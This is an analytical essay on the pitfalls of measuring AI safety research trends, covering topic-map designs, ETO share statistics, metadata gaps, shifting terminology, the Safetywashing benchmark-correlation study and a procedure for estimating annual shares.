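Kirchner and colleagues found that an outdated seed list can make a growing field seem to shrink. The way a mapper combines data from different years can also produce false trends.

### One map, yearly maps or a fixed map

A mapper can cluster the papers from all years together, make a separate map for each year and match the clusters, or keep one map and assign later papers to its clusters. Suppose a topic has no papers in 2020, 30 in 2022 and 200 in 2024, and a cluster needs at least 50 papers. Clustering all years together could give the topic its own cluster, which would include the 30 papers from 2022. With separate maps, the topic could have a cluster in 2024 but not in 2022. If the mapper keeps the 2020 map, the topic's papers will be assigned to other topics' clusters.

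| Design | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One map of all years | 0 papers | 30 papers | 200 papers |
| New map each year | No cluster | No cluster | New cluster of 200 |
| Map fixed in 2020 | No cluster | 30 papers in older clusters | 200 papers in older clusters |

Only the map of all years shows the topic's real growth. However, recent papers influence its clusters the most because there are more of them. In the conference count, 43% of the papers are from 2025 and 2026 and only 5% are from 2019, so a topic that was popular in 2019 and then faded might not get a cluster. Adding another year can also change the clusters for every earlier year. One remedy is to build the clusters from an equal number of papers per year and then assign the remaining papers to them.

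*Trajectories of Change* (2025) uses a single map but measures density instead of counting papers in clusters. For each period, it estimates how densely that period's papers surround a chosen paper. The chosen paper stays in the calculation even for periods before it was published. The estimate is an average over the period's papers, so growth in the whole field doesn't raise it. For example, if 40 of 2,000 papers are close to the chosen paper in one year and 300 of 10,000 are close in a later year, the number of nearby papers grows 7.5-fold, but the density grows only about 1.5-fold.

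Koneru, McCauley and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of scientific literature as metastable knowledge states*, made yearly maps of 19,177 social science and health papers from 2011 to 2018, using SPECTER, UMAP and HDBSCAN. They averaged the embeddings in each cluster and matched clusters from consecutive years if the averages had a cosine similarity above 0.95. A cluster with no match in the previous year counted as a birth, and one with no match in the next year counted as a death. Clusters could also continue, split or merge.

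Of the 318 events used to test the predictions, 157 were splits or merges. Some probably came from the method, since each year's map had only about 2,400 randomly chosen papers and about 46 clusters. To find out how many, a mapper could divide one year's papers into two random halves, map each half and match the clusters. Any splits or merges between the halves can't be due to the passage of time. Births and deaths can be misleading too. If a topic's vocabulary changes enough to lower the similarity from 0.96 to 0.94, this method records the death of one topic and the birth of another.

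*The Importance of Being Clustered* (2017), a study of statistics research since 1970, avoids the similarity cut-off by sorting the same papers into both the old and the new clusters. If 150 of the 200 papers in an old cluster go into one new cluster and 50 into another, the old topic has split 75% to 25%. According to the study, an earlier method couldn't show topics appearing or disappearing because it assumed a fixed number of topics.

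CSET's Map of Science is a fixed map. CSET last defined its clusters in 2025, and ETO adds new articles roughly monthly but doesn't add clusters. A new topic therefore looks like growth in older ones. Suppose 200 papers appear on a new way of supervising AI agents, and 120 mostly cite a cluster on adversarial attacks while 80 mostly cite one on reinforcement learning. The map would show growth in those two clusters. If the mapper counted only the first cluster as safety research, the safety count would leave out the other 80 papers.

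The percentage of safety-relevant papers in a fixed cluster can also change. Suppose 80% of a cluster's 1,000 papers were relevant when someone sampled it, but only 30% of the 1,000 papers added since then are. Applying the old percentage to all 2,000 papers would give 1,600 safety papers instead of 1,100.

ETO warns that its clusters are a snapshot and that users can't use its maps to track them over time. Since July 2026, it has offered the cluster data for download, including each cluster's total size and the number of its articles published in the last five years. Researchers could save successive releases and compare them, at least until CSET next redefines the clusters.

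### Growth in papers and growth in share

ETO reports that safety research grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022 but made up only 2% of AI research. The 2% is a pooled share, so it doesn't show whether the annual share was rising. AI research as a whole grew by 121% over the same period, according to ETO. Safety articles therefore multiplied by 4.15 and AI articles by 2.21, which means that the annual share multiplied by:

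4.15 ÷ 2.21 = 1.88

ETO's growth rates imply that safety's annual share of AI research almost doubled between 2017 and 2022, though ETO does not report this figure itself. The actual shares are harder to estimate, but if both kinds of research grew at steady rates, the totals of 30,000 safety articles and 1.2 million AI articles imply a share of about 1.7% in 2017 and 3.2% in 2022.

The same calculation works for individual countries. The table uses growth figures for 2019 to 2024 from ETO's pages on AI safety and AI as a whole, and the last two columns are calculated from those figures.

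| Country | Growth in safety articles | Growth in AI articles | Annual share multiplied by | Pooled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 35% | 1.2 | 4.5% |
| Germany | 139% | 43% | 1.7 | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 119% | 48% | 1.5 | 3.2% |
| China | 365% | 119% | 2.1 | 1.5% |
| India | 1,481% | 212% | 5.1 | 1.2% |

Safety's share of AI research rose in all five countries, and it rose fastest in the two where it had been lowest. India's share increased fivefold, but its pooled share is still the lowest in the table.

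Multiples are also unreliable when the first year has very few safety papers. In the conference count, the annual share rose about 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, but the 2019 share was based on nine papers. If the language model had missed another nine that year, the true increase would be only about 12-fold. The increase in percentage points would fall only from 8.0 to 7.7.

### The falling American share of safety research

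In ETO's three sets of results, the American share of safety articles fell from 40% to 30% and then to 21%. The American total also fell between the last two sets, from about 13,500 articles to the 11,829 that ETO now lists, so the steep drop in share may not reflect a real decline.

At least part of the fall must come from changes in ETO's data. The two periods share five years, so if ETO hadn't revised its data, there would have to be about 1,700 fewer American articles in 2024 than in 2018. That is very hard to believe. If the annual number grew by 66% at a steady rate from 2019 to 2024, the 11,829 articles would include about 1,500 from 2019 and 2,500 from 2024. The 2018 total would then have to be about 4,200, nearly three times as many as in 2019. Rounding can't explain the fall either, because even 29.5% of 44,000 is about 13,000, which is still more than 11,829.

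Missing affiliations are one possible cause of a fall in a country's measured share. ETO includes articles without affiliations in its worldwide totals but may leave them out of its country figures. If 300 of 1,000 articles are American and 30% of the 300 lose their affiliations, the measured American share falls from 30% to 21%, even though the research hasn't changed.

OpenAlex, one of ETO's sources, has had this problem. Jahn (2025) examined more than 13 million journal articles from 25 publishers in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*. In OpenAlex's data from September 2025, 95% of the articles from 2023 named an institution, compared with 61% of those from 2025. After OpenAlex moved to a new system in November, the figures were 84% and 54%. Jahn thinks that some publishers weren't supplying affiliations, and that OpenAlex may also have had technical problems. OpenAlex's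 *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports restoring institution identifiers for about 20 million works. If ETO's data lacked those affiliations, the American share could rise again in the next set of results without any real change in where the research was done.

However, missing affiliations probably aren't the whole explanation. Between the first and third sets of results, the American share of all AI articles fell only from 18% to 14%, and China's share of safety articles stayed at 12%. For missing affiliations to explain everything, American safety articles would have to be much more likely to lack them than other AI articles. That is possible if more of them are preprints, because open affiliation data for all of arXiv didn't exist until COMET (2026) used a language model to extract it.

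ETO also describes its new affiliation data as more accurate, so some of the fall may come from correcting earlier mistakes. Since Chinese safety research grew much faster, the United States probably did lose some of its share, but these figures can't show how much.

The worldwide totals may contain a similar false trend. If the number of safety articles grew at a steady rate, ETO's first set of results would include about 2,200 from 2017 and 9,100 from 2022. For the total to rise from 30,000 to 45,000 without revisions to earlier years, 2023 would need about 17,200 articles, 89% more than 2022. ETO did report an especially big jump in 2023, but late additions to earlier years could account for part of the higher total.

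Data for past years can change long after publication. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared OpenAlex's records of journal articles from 2018 to 2024 before and after the move to the new system. The number of articles changed slightly and the number of references increased, which could affect maps based on citations. The safest way to compare two periods is to recalculate both from the same copy of the data, with articles of unknown nationality listed separately.

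### When the words change

Even with perfect data, the label "safety" can cover different work over time. Training a model on human feedback, for example, was once mainly a safety topic but is now a normal part of making chatbots useful. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers on it in one year, 80 of them motivated by safety, and 1,000 several years later, 200 of them motivated by safety. A classifier that sorts papers by topic would show tenfold growth in this area of safety research, although the number of papers motivated by safety grew only 2.5-fold.

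Prestige can have a similar effect, because if reviewers and funders begin to value safety, researchers may mention it in abstracts that would previously have left it out. The definition of safety can also widen. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported in 2024 that "AI safety" had come to include concerns such as bias as well as existential risks, a change that some people in the field criticised and others praised.

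When researchers rename a problem, a search for the old term usually understates growth because it misses newer work. For example, a search for "adversarial examples" could find most research on fooling image classifiers but miss many papers on jailbreaking, even though both are about inputs that make a model misbehave. A search for "jailbreaking" alone would make the field appear to have grown from almost nothing.

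Word embeddings can be used to measure some changes in a term's meaning. *SciEvo* (2024) trains a separate set of embeddings on the papers from each period, so that terms used in similar contexts get similar vectors. One set may be rotated relative to another, so *SciEvo* finds the rotation that best aligns them before comparing them. This leaves the distances within each set unchanged. A mapper could then check whether "alignment" had moved away from "translation" and towards "human feedback". *Change Summarization of Diachronic Scholarly Paper Collections by Semantic Evolution Analysis* (2021) uses changes in the meaning of terms to identify the concepts that best represent how a collection has changed.

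These methods work best for common terms. *SciEvo* keeps any phrase that appears at least three times, but three uses are too few to show reliably what a new safety term means. The methods are therefore better for deciding which words in a definition or keyword list need checking than for correcting an estimate of the share of research that is safety work.

Publication habits can change too. Strauss and colleagues cite reports that AI companies are keeping more of their findings internal. If companies hold back safety research and other work at different rates, safety's share of published research could change even when its share of all research hasn't.

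### Safetywashing

Some work labelled as safety may mainly make models more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting capability improvements as safety improvements. It tested whether scores on safety benchmarks simply follow a model's general ability.

They combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capabilities score per model, using the first direction found by PCA, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100% if both put the models in the same order and −100% if the orders are opposite. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

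| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
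| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by this measure the first four benchmarks look like capability tests too. Ren and colleagues report in their summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, that around half of the benchmarks they examined were highly correlated with capabilities. But more capable models did worse on sycophancy, so researchers can't expect to fix sycophancy just by making models more capable.

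Ren and colleagues also describe a change in the meaning of "scalable oversight", which originally meant supervising systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. They say people increasingly use it for giving models feedback on each reasoning step and for improving models' performance in mathematics. A count that includes every paper using the term would therefore include more capabilities research over time.

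This is good evidence that a higher score on a "safety" benchmark may not mean progress on safety. It is weaker evidence about safety's share of papers, because a benchmark's correlation with capability doesn't show what researchers use it for. GPQA, for example, contains questions that most people can't answer, so researchers can use it to test whether a method helps people get reliable answers from a more knowledgeable system. The method may be useful for safety even though more capable models score higher on GPQA.

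The correlations can also change. According to the summary, TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with capabilities among weaker models, and sycophancy may follow the same pattern. The models tested included Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are now old, so the test needs repeating on current ones. The method also considers how steeply a benchmark score rises with capabilities. A reader commenting on the summary argued that, once the correlation is known, this slope adds information only about how much the scores vary between models, and that reporting the variation directly would be clearer.

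Ren and colleagues propose defining safety research as work on goals that are measurably separate from general capabilities. This definition may help funders, but it makes trends harder to measure, because the same kind of paper could count as safety research in one year and not in another if the correlation between progress on its goal and general capabilities changed.

In the conference count, 621 of the 2,328 safety papers are on alignment training or scalable oversight, the two subdomains closest to the disputed benchmarks. Leaving them all out would lower the pooled share from 4.2% to 3.1%. Even if all 621 were from 2026, removing them would leave that year's share at 3.2%, more than nine times the share in 2019. Reclassifying these papers could therefore greatly reduce the increase but not eliminate it.

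### Incomplete years and citation lag

Databases take time to add papers, so ETO's data for the latest two years is incomplete and can make research appear to slow down. This delay affects the safety share only if databases add safety papers sooner or later than other AI papers.

The safety share for a recent year can look too high if safety papers enter the database faster than other papers. Suppose researchers publish 10,000 AI papers in a year, 400 of them (4%) on safety. If the database quickly receives 90% of the safety papers, because most are preprints, but only 70% of the others, it has 360 safety papers out of 7,080, or 5.1%. The share will fall as the missing papers arrive. Analysts can check for this by saving a copy of the data each year and comparing the first estimate for a year with later ones. ETO's latest results stop at 2024, which avoids most of the problem.

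Citations take even longer to accumulate. In ETO's first two sets of results, the average for safety articles fell from 33 citations to 28, while the average for all AI articles stayed at 16. The drop may reflect the growth of safety research rather than a loss of influence, because a fast-growing field has many recent articles that have had little time to collect citations. When ETO identifies highly cited articles, it avoids this problem by taking the top 10% from each publication year.

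Citation-based maps can also miss recent papers. A search for papers that cite a seed list can find a new paper immediately, but a search for papers cited by later work can't find it until that work appears. In CSET's map, an article may also change clusters as it gains citations, so a recent year's figures can change even after the database has all of that year's papers.

### A procedure for annual shares

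Someone who wants to know whether safety's share of AI research is rising could do the following:

1. Write down the definition of safety research, with decisions on borderline cases, and freeze it along with the prompt and model version.
2. Collect the papers for every year at the same time and keep a copy.
3. Draw a random sample from every year, mix the samples together, hide the dates and have the same people label all of them.
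4. Use these labels to correct the machine count for each year separately.
5. Report the number of safety papers, the number of AI papers and the annual share with a 95% confidence interval for each year. Mark the latest two years as provisional, and note any changes in the data or in arXiv's rules.

Researchers should test the definition of safety work before the first step, as ETO did, because changing it partway through a series could look like a trend. For the same reason, they should label old and new papers together. People who labelled the 2019 papers in 2019 may have had a narrower idea of safety than labellers do now. Hiding the dates helps only a little, because an abstract that mentions a particular chatbot is easy to date.

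The samples need to be fairly large. If people label 1,000 papers from each of two years and find shares of 2% and 4%, the difference is 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 3.5. But if the shares are 2% and 3%, the interval runs from −0.4 to 2.4, so the share may not have risen. Raising the lower end of that interval to zero would take about 1,900 papers from each year. Combining the human labels with machine labels can reduce the number of papers people need to label.

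A frozen definition of safety work will eventually become outdated, because it may exclude problems nobody had thought of when it was written. The mapper should then write a new definition, apply it to every year and publish both series. If the share of safety work rises from 2% to 3% under the old definition and from 2% to 5% under the new one, two-thirds of the increase under the new definition comes from work that the old one excludes.
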